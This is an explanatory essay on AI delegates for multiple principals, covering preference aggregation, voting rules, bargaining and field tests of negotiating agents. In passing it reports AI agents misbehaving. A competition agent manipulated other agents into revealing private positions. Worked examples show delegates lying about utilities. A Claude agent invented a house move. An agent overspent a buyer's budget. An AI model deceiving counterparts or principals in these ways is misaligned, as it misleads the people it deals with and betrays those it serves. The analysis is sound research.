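Most researchers settle the matter by convention. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) gives everyone the same total utility, just as Ana and Ben each have 100 points. Another convention sets each person's best outcome at 1 and worst at 0. The two conventions can lead to different choices. Suppose Ana and Ben are choosing among three restaurants, and Ana likes only the first while Ben likes only the second and third, equally. If everyone's best outcome counts as 1, all three restaurants tie. If everyone's utilities must add up to 1, Ana's restaurant wins. Ben has less influence because he likes two restaurants and has only half a point for each.

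Choosing a scale is therefore partly a choice about fairness, and the neighbours should make it themselves instead of leaving it to a software default. With the Nash product, they don't have to choose a scale, but if Ben's numbers were three times larger because he drives to dialysis, that would have no more effect on the result than if he had exaggerated them.

### Principals with different beliefs

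Harsanyi's theorem assumes that everyone agrees about the facts. In *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, Desai, Critch and Russell (2018) asked what happens when people disagree, building on a result from Critch's *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (2017). In their example, two people own a robot that will divide a cake between them. Each values half the cake at 20 and the whole cake at 30. One is 90 per cent sure that the cake will look red to the robot and the other is 90 per cent sure that it will look green, though neither cares about the colour. If the robot halves the cake, each gets 20. If it gives the whole cake to whoever predicted the colour correctly, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27.

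No robot with fixed weights would do this. If one owner's weight is above two thirds, the robot gives her the whole cake whatever its colour, and if both weights are between one third and two thirds, it always halves the cake. Critch and Russell also check the borderline weights, which do no better. To be Pareto-efficient by the owners' own lights, the robot must judge each owner's prospects by that owner's beliefs and update the weights as evidence comes in:

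new wⱼ = wⱼ · Pⱼ(o) / Σₖ wₖ · Pₖ(o).

Here wⱼ is principal j's starting weight, and Pⱼ(o) is the probability j assigned to the robot's observations, given its actions. The formula has the same form as Bayes' rule, but it changes how much each person's wishes count.

Suppose Ana thinks it will rain on 90 per cent of November evenings and Ben thinks 60 per cent, and both treat the evenings as independent. They start with equal weights. If it rains on the first evening, Ana's weight becomes 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.30) = 0.60. If it rains again, her weight becomes 0.54 / (0.54 + 0.24) = 0.69. A third wet evening brings it to 0.77, and the program then gives her the bay as well as the charger, because 0.77 × 20 is more than 0.23 × 60. If the first evening had been dry, Ben's weight would have risen to 0.8 and he would have got both, even though the rain doesn't affect what either of them needs.

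Desai and colleagues tested such an agent on a simulated frozen lake. One principal believed that every move would succeed and wanted the agent to reach goal 1. The other believed that moves failed a fifth of the time and wanted goal 2. On a lake where moves always succeeded, the agent set out for goal 2, then turned towards goal 1 after eight successful moves. On a slippery lake, the first slip cut the first principal's weight to zero. Because the formula multiplies weights, a weight of zero stays at zero, so a principal who was certain and wrong can never regain influence.

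People probably wouldn't accept this, even though both owners of the cake agree to the bet in advance and people do make bets knowingly. Critch and Russell suggest that making such bets explicit could help produce contracts that appeal to both sides. But the owners expect 27 each only because their beliefs contradict each other. Whatever the real chance of a red cake, at most one of them can do better on average than the 20 that half a cake would have given. Desai and colleagues warn that the loser may also be tempted to end the cooperation. In their simulations, the losing principal's expected reward, by her own estimate, fell sharply once the agent changed course.

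The theorem also assumes that the principals know one another's beliefs and still disagree, which Critch and Russell call a critical assumption. Neighbours who discussed the weather would probably come to agree more. If they still disagreed, the program could use the better forecaster's predictions without giving her wishes more weight. That policy would not be efficient according to the neighbours' original beliefs, but it would be much easier to explain to the neighbour whose forecast was wrong.

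### Reasons to misstate a preference

In an assistance game with one person, she has no reason to mislead a robot that shares her goal. Fickinger and colleagues study games with several people, where the robot maximises their combined welfare but each person looks after her own. Suppose the program uses the Nash product and Ben falsely claims that the charger is worth 75 to him and the bay 25. The program will give him the bay and a third of the charger nights. By his true values, he gets about 73 points instead of the 60 he would get by being honest, and Ana drops from 80 to 53.

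People can also mislead a robot by how they act. Fickinger and colleagues (2020) simulated a robot that pools two people's demonstrations and infers one reward function from them. The second person did best by behaving naturally when the first person's goal overlapped with hers, but when the first wanted something quite different, she did better by taking a route she would never have chosen for herself. Another 2020 paper by Fickinger, Critch and colleagues, subtitled *Definition and Collegial Mechanisms*, gives a real case of exaggeration. Microsoft's chatbot Tay learned from Twitter users, and within 24 hours it was making racist remarks because pranksters had fed it extreme messages.

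A better rule cannot remove this temptation altogether. The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem concerns rules that choose a single winner when people may have any preferences. If three or more outcomes can win and no one person always decides the winner, somebody will sometimes gain by misreporting their preferences. Gibbard later proved a similar result for rules that involve chance.

Designers can get around the theorem by limiting the preferences people may have or by making people worse off if they lie. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the first method with three people who rate a chatbot's answer at 3, 6 and 6. The first person can pull the average down from 5 to 4 by reporting 0, but the median stays at 6. If each person only wants the result to be as close as possible to her own rating,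 nobody gains by lying when the median is used.

The second method is to learn from choices that have consequences for the people who make them. Imagine three people vote on three options, with ties broken at random, and one of them values the options at 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. The other two vote for her second and third choices. If she votes honestly, the result is a three-way tie, worth 0.33 to her on average. If she votes for her second choice, it wins and she gets 0.4, so she does better by lying. Now suppose each voter must also live with the option she votes for before the group's decision takes effect. Voting honestly is then worth 0.83 to her (0.5 + 0.33), while lying is worth 0.8 (0.4 + 0.4). In this setting, the second paper finds that the share of possible preferences open to such manipulation falls from a third to a ninth. The program would therefore learn more from a month in which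 Ana and Ben each use the slots they ask for than from a questionnaire.

Recent work applies these ideas to training language models. According to *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a single dishonest annotator can make existing methods perform almost arbitrarily badly, and without further assumptions, any method that removes the incentive to lie must fall short of the best policy by a constant amount. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) finds that if annotators can misstate only which answer they prefer, and not how strongly, the usual training converges to a rule that gives them no reason to lie. The two results are compatible because they allow different kinds of lie. They suggest that asking people how strongly they prefer an answer would help with efficiency but also give them another way to lie.

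### Pooled comparisons as votes

Training a chatbot on many people's comparisons resembles holding an election, though developers seldom think of it that way. If Ana and Ben's program fitted one Bradley-Terry model to both neighbours' answers, it would infer a single person with a mild preference for the charger, which describes neither of them. A delegate that cannot see Ana's calendar blends her two kinds of day in much the same way. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) makes the general point that a type of model may fit every individual and still fail to fit their pooled choices.

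*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) shows that, with unlimited data, random pairings and a flexible enough model, the pooled model ranks options by their Borda count, meaning an option's average chance of beating another option. This happens because, at the best fit, the model's predicted average win rate for each option matches the real one, and a higher score always means a higher predicted win rate. Halpern and colleagues trace the match between predicted and real win rates to a 1929 paper by Ernst Zermelo on scoring tournaments.

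Siththaranjan and colleagues describe a college admissions chatbot whose users are mostly well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for students from low-income families. Suppose including the information lowers utility by one point for each of the richer 80 per cent and raises it by 20 points for each of the others. Average utility rises by 3.2 points, but users prefer the answer without the information in four out of five comparisons, so the chatbot learns to leave it out. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average utility from such comparisons, no matter how many there are. They also warn that giving more weight to extreme preferences could be dangerous in other cases.

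With three or more options, the choice of voting rule matters even when everyone votes honestly. Conitzer and colleagues give an example with 23 voters and options A, B and C. Four voters rank them ABC, four ACB, nine BCA, four CAB and two CBA. The last two rows below apply rules that Halpern and colleagues discuss to the same votes.

| Rule | How it decides | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Borda count | average support against the other options | C |
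| Instant run-off | drops the option with fewest first places and transfers its votes | A |
| Ranked pairs | ignores the narrowest majority in a cycle | B |
| Copeland | counts majority contests won | three-way tie |
| Maximal lottery | picks at random, with odds that no other lottery beats on average | B 64%, A 27%, C 9% |

Most voters prefer A to B, most prefer B to C, and most prefer C to A, so whichever option wins, most voters would have preferred another. Standard training would favour C, which the fewest voters rank first. According to Halpern and colleagues, many developers replace conflicting labels with the majority's choice before training, and so switch to the Copeland rule, perhaps without realising it.

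The Borda count is also sensitive to near-copies. Suppose 13 of 23 people prefer answer X to answer Y, and someone adds Y′, a slightly worse paraphrase of Y that everyone ranks just below it. Y now beats X by 33 points to 26. This is a practical weakness because language models produce paraphrases constantly. Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy that gives less weight to answers that have many similar answers, although someone still has to decide which answers count as similar. They also report that a reward model that scores answers by shared features can rank one answer below another even when every annotator prefers the first, which a plain Borda count would never do.

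### Choosing the rule openly

Conitzer and colleagues argue that training on diverse feedback already involves combining it in some way, so developers should choose the method deliberately, using social choice theory, the study of collective decisions. They expect this to make systems fairer, reduce factual mistakes and increase public acceptance. In one of their proposals, jurors each rank the same set of answers, a published rule combines the rankings, and the developer trains the reward model on the result. In another, a model predicts how each member of a representative sample would rate an answer, and a rule combines the predictions. The second is cheaper, but it depends on how well the model can predict the ratings of people who were never asked.

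Conitzer and colleagues argue that the proposal is workable despite Arrow's impossibility theorem. Kenneth Arrow proved that a rule for combining people's rankings of three or more options must make one person a dictator if it accepts any set of rankings, returns a consistent ranking, respects unanimous preferences and ranks A against B only by how people rank those two. They point out that designers can relax the last condition, which leaves many reasonable rules. The theorem rules out a perfect method, but developers who avoid the subject also end up with an imperfect one.

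*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) helps with the choice by comparing methods on the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility the method achieves. This ratio grows with β, a measure of how sharply people's choices respond to differences in utility. For large β, the ratio is about β/2 for Nash learning from human feedback, which extends the maximal lottery to language models, and no method does better on this measure. The ratio for standard training is at least about β, and it can be far worse when developers add the usual penalty for drifting from the original model. Halpern and colleagues explain that the analysis puts everyone's utilities on a scale from 0 to 1, so it assumes an answer to the scale problem.

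Asking each person for more than one comparison can also help. With only one each, an indifferent population looks the same as one split evenly between strong opposing views. Halpern and colleagues report that two comparisons per person are enough to tell these populations apart under fairly mild assumptions, so designers could use the Nash product or an egalitarian rule.

A system can also record disagreement instead of averaging it away. Siththaranjan and colleagues train a model to estimate a range of scores for each answer. They tested it on data that mixed judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness without labelling which was which. When one version scored each answer near the bottom of its range, it ranked a harmful answer above a safe one 13 per cent of the time, down from 32 per cent, with no loss of accuracy on helpfulness. An ordinary reward model trained on the same data did so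 25 per cent of the time and was two points more accurate on helpfulness. Ana and Ben's program could ask them before acting when the range is wide.

Other designs keep several reward models, each representing a different outlook. Halpern and colleagues explain that such a system can show users a selection of answers, look for a consensus statement, or pick one outlook at random each time. Random choice suits a charger, because over a month it works much like taking turns, but it is harder to defend for a one-time decision. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* argues that a single shared policy may be better where a common standard of truth or safety matters more than individual taste.

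A group that cannot agree may prefer separate systems. Conitzer and colleagues compare this to diners who split up and go to different restaurants, but they note that AI systems with different goals may still have to interact and could come into conflict. Even if Ana and Ben each had their own agent, they would still have to share one charger.

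## How agents for different people reach an agreement

Once Ana and Ben each have a delegate, no single program can impose a rule on both of them. The two delegates must agree on how to split the charger and the bay, and each can use only what it has learned about its own principal.

### From a utility model to a deal

Before a delegate can negotiate, it needs a utility model that scores every possible split. It also needs to know the fallback, which is what its principal gets if the talks fail. In the running example, the fallback is zero for both neighbours. If Ana could instead use a public charger worth 50 points to her, her delegate should refuse any split worth less than 50.

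To choose an offer, the delegate weighs what the offer would bring against the chance that the other side turns it down. In 2004, Gal, Pfeffer and colleagues, in *Learning Social Preferences in Games*, gave a program this rule for trading with people:

expected value = P(accept) × value of the offer + [1 − P(accept)] × fallback.

Suppose Ana's delegate is choosing between two offers. The modest offer gives Ana the charger and Ben the bay. It is worth 80 to Ana, and Ben's delegate will accept it with probability 0.9. The greedy offer also gives Ana half the bay nights, which raises its worth to her to 90 but lowers the probability of acceptance to 0.7. If Ana's fallback is worth zero, the expected value is 72 for the modest offer and 63 for the greedy one. If her fallback is the public charger, worth 50 to her, the expected values are 77 and 78. The greedy offer is then slightly better, because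 Ana loses less if Ben's delegate refuses.

To estimate the chance that the other side will accept an offer, an agent needs a model of how they decide. Gal and colleagues fitted one to 192 games in which people traded coloured tiles to reach a goal square. It gives a learned weight to each of four features of an offer: the responder's gain, the two players' joint gain, how far the responder would finish ahead of the proposer, and how much more she would gain than the proposer. The logistic function turns the weighted total into a probability. The fitted weights implied that people cared about joint gains as well as their own, so a program using the model sometimes proposed trades in which the responder would lose points. In one game, a player with 170 points accepted a trade that lowered her score by 20 and raised the program's from 45 to 70.

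Each reply is also evidence about what the other side wants. Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, built agents that infer these wants by Bayes' rule in a chip-trading game. A green chip is worth 50 cents to everyone. Each player has private values for the other colours, between 10 cents and a dollar. If a player gives up five green chips for four blue ones, blue must be worth more than 62.5 cents to her, so the agent discards every lower value and rescales the probabilities of the rest. This inference assumes that players accept any trade that profits them. If someone refuses a profitable offer because she finds it stingy, the agent will wrongly infer that she doesn't want the chips.

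Ana's delegate would learn little this way, because Ben's fallback is worth zero to him and he gains from almost any offer. It could learn more by offering Ben's delegate a choice between two packages that are each worth 80 to Ana, such as one where she gets all the charger nights and one where she gets three quarters of them plus the whole bay. The first leaves Ben the bay, and the second leaves him a quarter of the charger nights. If his delegate picks the first, he probably values the charger at less than four times the bay.

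The last decision a delegate makes is when to accept an offer. It should accept if the offer is worth more than continuing to negotiate, allowing for the chance that the talks collapse. Accepting early can be a mistake even when the offer is good. In one of the chip games, a player made $1.80 by swapping nine red chips for nine blue ones. On the next turn, another player offered a swap of ten for ten that would have made her $2.00, but she had only one red chip left.

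### The Nash bargaining solution

Economists have a standard answer to the question of where two rational parties should end up. The Nash bargaining solution is the agreement with the highest Nash product:

maximise (u_A − d_A) × (u_B − d_B).

Here u_A and u_B are the two parties' utilities from the agreement, and d_A and d_B are their fallbacks. An agreement counts only if it leaves neither party below its fallback. As Gal and colleagues recount, John Nash listed conditions that any reasonable solution should meet and showed that only this one meets them all. The agreement must be Pareto-efficient, and it must treat the parties alike if their positions are identical. It must also stay the same if someone rescales one party's utilities or removes options that the parties would not have chosen.

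Critics have mostly objected to the last condition. In 1975 Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky proposed a solution that drops it and gives each party the same fraction of the most it could get. Ana and Ben could each get at most 100 points, so this solution gives them about 67 each, while Nash's formula gives them 80 and 60.

Two agents could reach the Nash solution by sharing their utilities and having a program calculate it. They could also take turns making offers, which in Rubinstein's model leads to nearly the same agreement when both sides are patient. Either way, the agreement depends on the utilities the agents use, which may be mistaken or misreported.

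### A mistake and a lie

The table shows the deal the formula produces when the delegates report the true utilities, when Ana's delegate makes a mistake, and when Ben's delegate lies. The last column gives each deal's true value to the neighbours.

| Utilities in use (charger/bay) | Ana gets | Ben gets | True value to Ana, Ben |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana 80/20, Ben 40/60 (both true) | the charger | the bay | 80, 60 |
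| Ana 30/70 (mistaken), Ben 40/60 | five sixths of the bay nights | the charger and a sixth of the bay nights | 17, 50 |
| Ana 80/20, Ben 70/30 (false) | five sevenths of the charger nights | the bay and two sevenths of the charger nights | 57, 71 |

This mistake could easily happen, because Ana does value the charger at 30 and the bay at 70 when her sister is staying, and her delegate may have asked its questions that week. On those figures, Ana should have the bay and Ben the charger, for a product of 70 × 40 = 2,800. Giving Ben a share s of the bay nights changes the product to 70(1 − s) × (40 + 60s), which is largest when s is one sixth. By the delegate's figures, this deal is worth 58 points to Ana, but on an ordinary week it is worth only 17 to her. Ben also loses, although his delegate made no error.

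In the third case, Ben's delegate falsely claims that the charger is worth 70 to him, the same kind of lie Ben could tell a shared program. If Ana keeps a share x of the charger nights, the product is 80x × (100 − 70x), which is largest when x is five sevenths. Compared with the honest deal, Ben gains 11 points and Ana loses 23.

After the mistake, both neighbours would do better if Ana gave Ben her bay nights in return for the charger. After the lie, no trade would help them both, so the deal is still Pareto-efficient by their true values, but Ben has taken some of Ana's share. An auditor who checked only for missed gains would therefore find the mistake but not the lie.

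Small errors in the delegate's estimate do Ana no harm here. Her delegate reaches the same deal whenever it estimates the charger's value to her at 50 or more, even if it thinks she is almost indifferent. If the estimate is a little above 40, she also gets a sixth of the bay nights. Just below 40, however, the formula gives the charger to Ben, and the deal's true value to her falls from 83 to 17. A delegate therefore has most reason to question Ana further when its estimate is near a point where the charger would switch from one person to the other.

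Ben's payoff from lying also drops suddenly if his delegate exaggerates too much. The more it claims for the charger, the more he gets, up to nearly 75 points as the claim approaches 80. A claim above 80 would imply that he cares more about the charger, relative to the bay, than Ana does. He would then get five eighths of the charger nights and no parking, worth 25 points to him. If Ana's delegate lies by claiming 45/55 while Ben's is honest, she gets the charger and one bay night in eleven, a gain of about two points. But if Ben's delegate also lies, claiming 70/30, Ana gets the bay and Ben the charger, worth 20 and 40 points. Each delegate can therefore gain by lying alone, but if both lie, their principals together lose more than half of what honesty would have brought them.

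### Guarding against errors and lies

One response is to check the other side's claims. Ben's delegate could support its claim with his mileage or charging history, and a contract could reopen the split if he left his charger nights unused. These records show what Ben did, which isn't quite the same as what he would give up. Ana's delegate can test that by offering half the charger nights in place of the bay. Someone who really valued the charger nights at 70 and the bay at 30 would accept, since half the nights would be worth 35. The real Ben would give up 60 points for 20, so his delegate must either refuse, which casts doubt on its claim, or accept and leave him 40 points worse off.

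Another response is to use a mechanism in which no one gains by lying. Suppose the neighbours agree to start with half the nights each on both items, which is worth 50 points to each of them. Each delegate then says yes or no to a single trade, Ana's half of the bay for Ben's half of the charger, and the trade goes ahead only if both say yes. Neither delegate can gain from a false answer, because the answers don't affect the terms. Here both say yes, and the neighbours end up with 80 and 60 points.

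The fixed terms can prevent trades that would benefit both neighbours. If Ben had valued the charger at 55 and the bay at 45, his delegate would have refused, although both neighbours would have gained from a trade in which he gave up fewer charger nights. A better design could not avoid such losses altogether, because, as Qian and colleagues point out, when bargainers have private information, no mechanism for decentralised bargaining can guarantee both efficient outcomes and a reason to be truthful.

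Ana's delegate can also limit what it discloses. Ben's delegate would need to know Ana's figures to push its claim safely close to 80, so keeping them private makes a large lie risky. But if both delegates hide everything, they may never notice that one neighbour mainly wants power and the other mainly wants parking. As a reasonable compromise, Ana's delegate can say that the charger matters more to her than the bay without saying how much more. The offers it makes and refuses will still gradually reveal her figures.

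None of this would catch the mistake in the second case, since Ana's delegate reports exactly what it has learned, so it has to ask her again. The most useful question is about the pending deal: would she rather have the bay five nights in six, or the charger every night? If her answers are as noisy as in the earlier examples, a reply of "charger" multiplies the odds of 80/20 over 30/70 by about five. She may well also mention that her sister went home on Sunday.

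An agent that asked its user about every deal would save them little work. In *The Coasean Singularity*, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues treat teaching agents when to act alone and when to defer as a separate design problem. Some limits shouldn't depend on the agent's judgement. Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* describes a buyer who hoped to spend $500 on an iPhone that usually costs $1,000. The agent negotiated a discount and bought the phone for $900. A $500 spending cap in the payment system would have blocked the purchase even if the agent judged it a good deal.

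### Learning to negotiate

A program can learn to negotiate through supervised learning on records of human negotiations, where it practises predicting what a person would say next and how the items would be divided. It also picks up people's habits from these records, including bad ones. In reinforcement learning, the program negotiates repeatedly with a partner and adjusts towards whatever gets it better outcomes. Researchers call this self-play when the partner is a copy of the program or learns alongside it.

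Self-play lets agents practise without limit and needs no human data, but they learn only whether a tactic works on their partner. Two copies of an agent might settle on a rule that whoever speaks first gets the larger share, or start using "I insist" to signal that they are ready to give way. They would agree quickly and score well together, but a human neighbour would resent the rule and misread the signal.

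The experiment by Gal and colleagues gives some idea of how much worse agents do when they ignore human conventions. They compared four ways of making offers to people over 21 games each. One program played the game's Nash equilibrium, the kind of strategy that successful self-play tends towards. It proposed the trade that was best for itself among those that left the other player no worse off. Another program proposed the Nash bargaining solution, a third used the model of acceptance learned from human play, and people made the fourth set of offers.

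| Who made the offers | Total reward | Accepted | Refused | No offer made |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program with a model of people | 2,880 | 16 | 5 | 0 |
| People | 2,440 | 16 | 1 | 4 |
| Nash bargaining program | 2,400 | 14 | 2 | 5 |
| Nash equilibrium program | 2,100 | 13 | 8 | 0 |

The equilibrium program did worst because people turned down profitable offers. They probably did so because the offers seemed unfair. Only ten people took part in this phase, and the experimenters let them think that every partner was human. The other program's lead over people was also not statistically significant by the usual standard. The evidence for its lead over the equilibrium program is stronger and agrees with many other experiments in which one person proposes how to share a sum and another can only accept or refuse. Most proposers offer half, and most refused offers are under a quarter.

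In *Targeted Data Acquisition for Evolving Negotiation Agents* (2021), Kwon, Karamcheti and colleagues tried to combine the two kinds of training. Their learner, Alice, practised against a partner, Bob, which they had first trained on human dialogues. Alice could therefore adapt to something besides its own habits, but Bob couldn't reply sensibly to moves that the dialogues didn't contain. In one transcript, Alice keeps demanding every item and Bob keeps repeating the same counter-offer, until both finish with nothing. Kwon and colleagues therefore selected the 500 negotiations that Bob was worst at predicting, had an expert supply good replies, retrained Bob on them and had Alice practise against Bob again. They report that the resulting agent struck the best balance between its own score and efficient deals, both in simulation and with 101 human partners.

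Agents that negotiate for people are now built on language models, which are trained on text containing many examples of human bargaining before anyone trains them to negotiate. This should make the agents less likely to develop private codes, but they may still bargain differently from people.

### People, language models and statistical agents

Qian and colleagues tested this with their chip game. They put 216 people into groups of three, gave each player ten chips of each colour, and had the players take turns proposing trades, with nine proposals per game. Players received the value they gained as a cash bonus. The researchers then replayed all 144 games from the same starting positions, with groups made up entirely of one language model or of the Bayesian agents described earlier. The language models were the May 2024 versions of GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which are now old.

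The benchmark for each group was the best result that a planner who knew everyone's values could achieve without leaving anybody worse off. The Bayesian agents achieved 74 to 80 per cent of that result, depending on the number of colours. In the three-colour game, people and GPT-4o did about equally well, at 59 and 62 per cent. Gemini achieved less than half. Instructing the model to draft several proposals and choose among them did not help much.

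People and GPT-4o reached similar totals in different ways. People tended to offer about one chip for one chip, and many said afterwards that they had tried to be fair, though their partners were anonymous and the game gave them no reason to build a reputation. The language models made concessions, sometimes offering as many as five chips for one, and other copies of the same model readily accepted. The models often traded away chips that they later needed for better trades. The Bayesian agents asked for more than they offered and were often refused, but the trades that went through made up for the refusals.

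The Bayesian agents' success looks less impressive beside the failure of Gal's equilibrium program, which also demanded as much as a rational partner would accept. The Bayesian agents faced partners who accepted any profitable trade and never took offence. Qian and colleagues didn't pair players from different groups, so their results don't show how the same agents would fare against people, or what a generous language model would lose to a demanding opponent. Their players also couldn't talk, so the language models couldn't use most of what they are good at.

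The combined result for both people is a poor guide by itself for somebody choosing a delegate. If Ana's delegate behaved as GPT-4o did, she and her neighbour might together do about as well as they would face to face, even though Ana gave up far more than she needed to. She should look at the delegate's offers and missed opportunities as well as the deals it closes.

### A competition with 180,000 negotiations

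Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing AI Negotiations*, ran the largest test of talking agents, with 278 people from more than 40 countries writing the prompts. Entrants practised by having agents haggle over a used lamp, saw how their agents did with a used table they hadn't prepared for, and then revised their prompts for the final. In all, 451 agents conducted 180,098 negotiations.

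In the final round, each agent negotiated with every other agent twice. In one scenario, the agents negotiated only the price of a chair, so one side's gain was the other's loss. The other scenarios, a rental contract and a job contract, had several terms, so both sides could gain by trading concessions. GPT-4.5 scored every prompt from 0 to 100 for warmth, meaning friendliness and understanding of the other side's needs, and for dominance, meaning firmness in pressing one's own needs. Vaccaro and colleagues then used regressions to relate both scores to the results.

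Warm agents did better on nearly every measure. They earned more points in the contract talks, claimed more value in the chair sale, created more joint value and left the other side more satisfied. Dominance helped agents claim value in the chair sale but had no significant effect on most other outcomes. Among only the negotiations that ended in a deal, however, warm agents earned fewer points than cold ones, and dominant agents earned more.

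Vaccaro and colleagues attribute this to negotiations that end without a deal. In an invented example, a warm agent that closes nine deals in ten for 50 points each averages 45 points per negotiation, while a ruthless one that closes six in ten for 65 points each averages 39. MIT Sloan's *Even AI won’t tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026) describes an entry whose prompt called for ruthless tactics and dismissed fairness. Other agents walked away so often that it struggled to claim any value. A more successful entry instructed its agent to act as a therapist and build rapport above everything, then use what it had learned to extract as much value as possible.

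Warm agents may have closed difficult negotiations that colder agents failed to close, which would lower the warm agents' average among completed deals. Warmth was also not assigned at random, so people who wrote warm prompts may have written better prompts in other ways. The agents gave the satisfaction ratings, although a separate check found a correlation of 0.58 with ratings by people. The agents met as strangers each time, so the results don't cover parties who bargain repeatedly.

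Jared Curhan, one of the researchers, told Walsh in *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations* that warmth may matter less when one side has very poor alternatives, since that side may keep negotiating even if the other treats it badly. This is relevant to Ana and Ben, who both have a fallback of zero. A cold delegate might get away with more in their building than it did in the competition, at least until one of them found another place to charge.

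The overall winner prepared for each of its nearly 400 negotiations by reasoning through its goals, how much each issue mattered and when it would walk away. Another entry excelled at claiming value by manipulating opposing agents into disclosing their private positions. Developers will have to fix this vulnerability to manipulation before people can trust agents with secrets.

### Cheaper bargaining

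Economists are interested in delegates mainly because bargaining is expensive. Shahidi and colleagues build on Ronald Coase's 1937 argument that the cost of using markets explains much of how people organise firms and trade. To trade, people have to find out prices, negotiate terms, write a contract and check that the other side keeps to it. These tasks take people hours, and software could do them cheaply.

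If that happens, some deals will take less effort. Others will happen for the first time, because the gain used to be too small to justify the haggling. Ana and Ben are unlikely to meet every Sunday to reassign the charger, but their delegates could do it every night. Anthropic's *Project Deal*, in which agents struck 186 deals over employees' belongings, is an example of such small trades. Delegates can also wait. Most bargaining models assume that people want to finish because their time is valuable, whereas a delegate is limited mainly by computing power, so it can start early, hold many conversations at once and keep going for months.

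Shahidi and colleagues expect a further gain from better market design. Economists have long known of stable matching procedures, which pair applicants with jobs so that no applicant and employer would both prefer each other to the matches they got. Each participant must rank many options, which few people will do. An AI agent that has learned a person's preferences could write the ranking for them.

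These benefits depend on the delegate knowing what Ana wants, which is much harder in some tasks than in others. Shahidi and colleagues contrast someone selling a house, who mostly cares about price and speed, with someone buying one, who may care about dozens of things. Ana's problem had only two items, and she still lost most of her potential gain when the delegate estimated her preferences wrongly.

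Making it easier to act also has side effects. When software lets people quickly send tailored job applications, each applicant sensibly sends more, and employers receive so many that choosing the right person becomes harder. Delegates that effortlessly ask for quotes and open negotiations could flood landlords, sellers and customer-service departments in the same way. Firms may respond with fees, limits or more confusing prices. Many economists expected prices to converge once the internet made them easy to compare, but they largely did not.

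Making a market more efficient doesn't determine who gets the savings. If delegates reveal what their principals would pay, sellers can charge each person accordingly. If delegates hide it to get a better price, they lose some of the efficiency that was meant to justify using them. A company that supplies both the marketplace and the delegate may steer people towards its own offers. (One of Shahidi's co-authors works for Amazon, although the chapter states that its views are the authors' own.) Differences in agents' skill also affect prices. Stanford HAI reports that in simulated retail haggling, buyers with weaker agents paid around 2 per cent more than buyers whose agents matched the seller's. The difference is small on one purchase, but people who couldn't afford a better agent would pay it repeatedly. Shahidi and colleagues treat the net effect on welfare as an open empirical question.

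## Tests of AI delegates with real people

Researchers have begun to send agents into markets on behalf of people who own the goods and have to live with the results. These tests measure how well a delegate knows what its principal wants, how good a deal it gets, and how satisfied the principal feels. A delegate can do well on one measure and badly on another. Ana's delegate could know that she values the charger at 80 and still settle for half the nights. It could also bargain perfectly but pursue preferences she doesn't have. Ana might be satisfied in either case, because she doesn't see the better deal she could have had.

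### Two markets at Anthropic

In December 2025, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, set up a classified-ads market called Project Deal for 69 of its employees. Each person had $100 to spend, which Anthropic paid afterwards as a gift card, adjusted for what they had bought and sold. Claude first interviewed each person for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, what prices they had in mind and how their agent should negotiate. Their answers shaped the agent's instructions. The agents then took turns in random order on the company's Slack chat to list items, make offers and close deals, and they could not check anything with the people they represented.

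Anthropic ran four copies of the market at once. In two, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model, instead. The participants didn't know about the comparison, and they found out which market was real only after a survey about all four. The real one was an all-Opus market, where agents closed 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total. People then met and handed over the goods. Recent research on negotiating agents had mostly used imaginary items, which nobody wanted to keep or get rid of.

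Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026) was a more controlled follow-up. Each of the 201 participants, all employees in six offices, brought a book to give away and talked with Claude for five minutes about what they like to read. Their agents then pitched and haggled on an open trading floor, aiming to get everyone a book they would enjoy. Each person also ranked ten books, so the researchers could compare the agent's idea of that person's taste with the person's own ranking. Afterwards, the researchers re-ran every trading floor dozens of times with other models and instructions.

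### What the agents knew

On average, an agent put two books in the same order as its person for 61 per cent of the 45 possible pairs of ten books. That is 27 or 28 pairs, compared with 22 or 23 by chance. Anthropic considers this surprisingly good for such a short conversation, but it is an unreliable basis for trading. If an agent held a random book, was offered another random book, and swapped whenever its ranking favoured the new one, its person would end up with a book she likes less in 39 per cent of swaps. The 61 per cent figure also doesn't measure how much each mistake matters. Confusing a person's first choice with her tenth is worse than confusing her fifth with her sixth, because it could leave her with her least favourite book instead of her favourite.

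A delegate sometimes needs to know what a person has as well as what they like. One participant in Project Deal found at the exchange that his agent had bought him the exact snowboard he already owned. Anthropic found it uncanny that the agent had modelled his preferences so accurately from so little information. If he had ranked ten snowboards in advance, as people later ranked books, the agent might well have scored full marks. But it didn't know what he had at home, and a second identical snowboard was worth much less to him than the first. Ana's delegate would make the same kind of mistake if it gave up the bay to win charger nights for a week when her car was at the garage. An interview therefore needs to cover both possessions and tastes, and ten minutes doesn't leave much time for that.

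Agents may also make things up when they lack information. In another exchange, one employee's agent offered a free day with her dog, and the other agent apologised for a slow reply, saying it had been busy moving into a new place. Nobody had mentioned a move. Anthropic suspects that Claude was imitating a person chatting online. The employees and the dog had their day out, so the invention did no harm, but a landlord might rely on a similar remark about a tenant's circumstances. Anthropic cites these inventions as a reason for further safeguards when agents are used outside an experiment.

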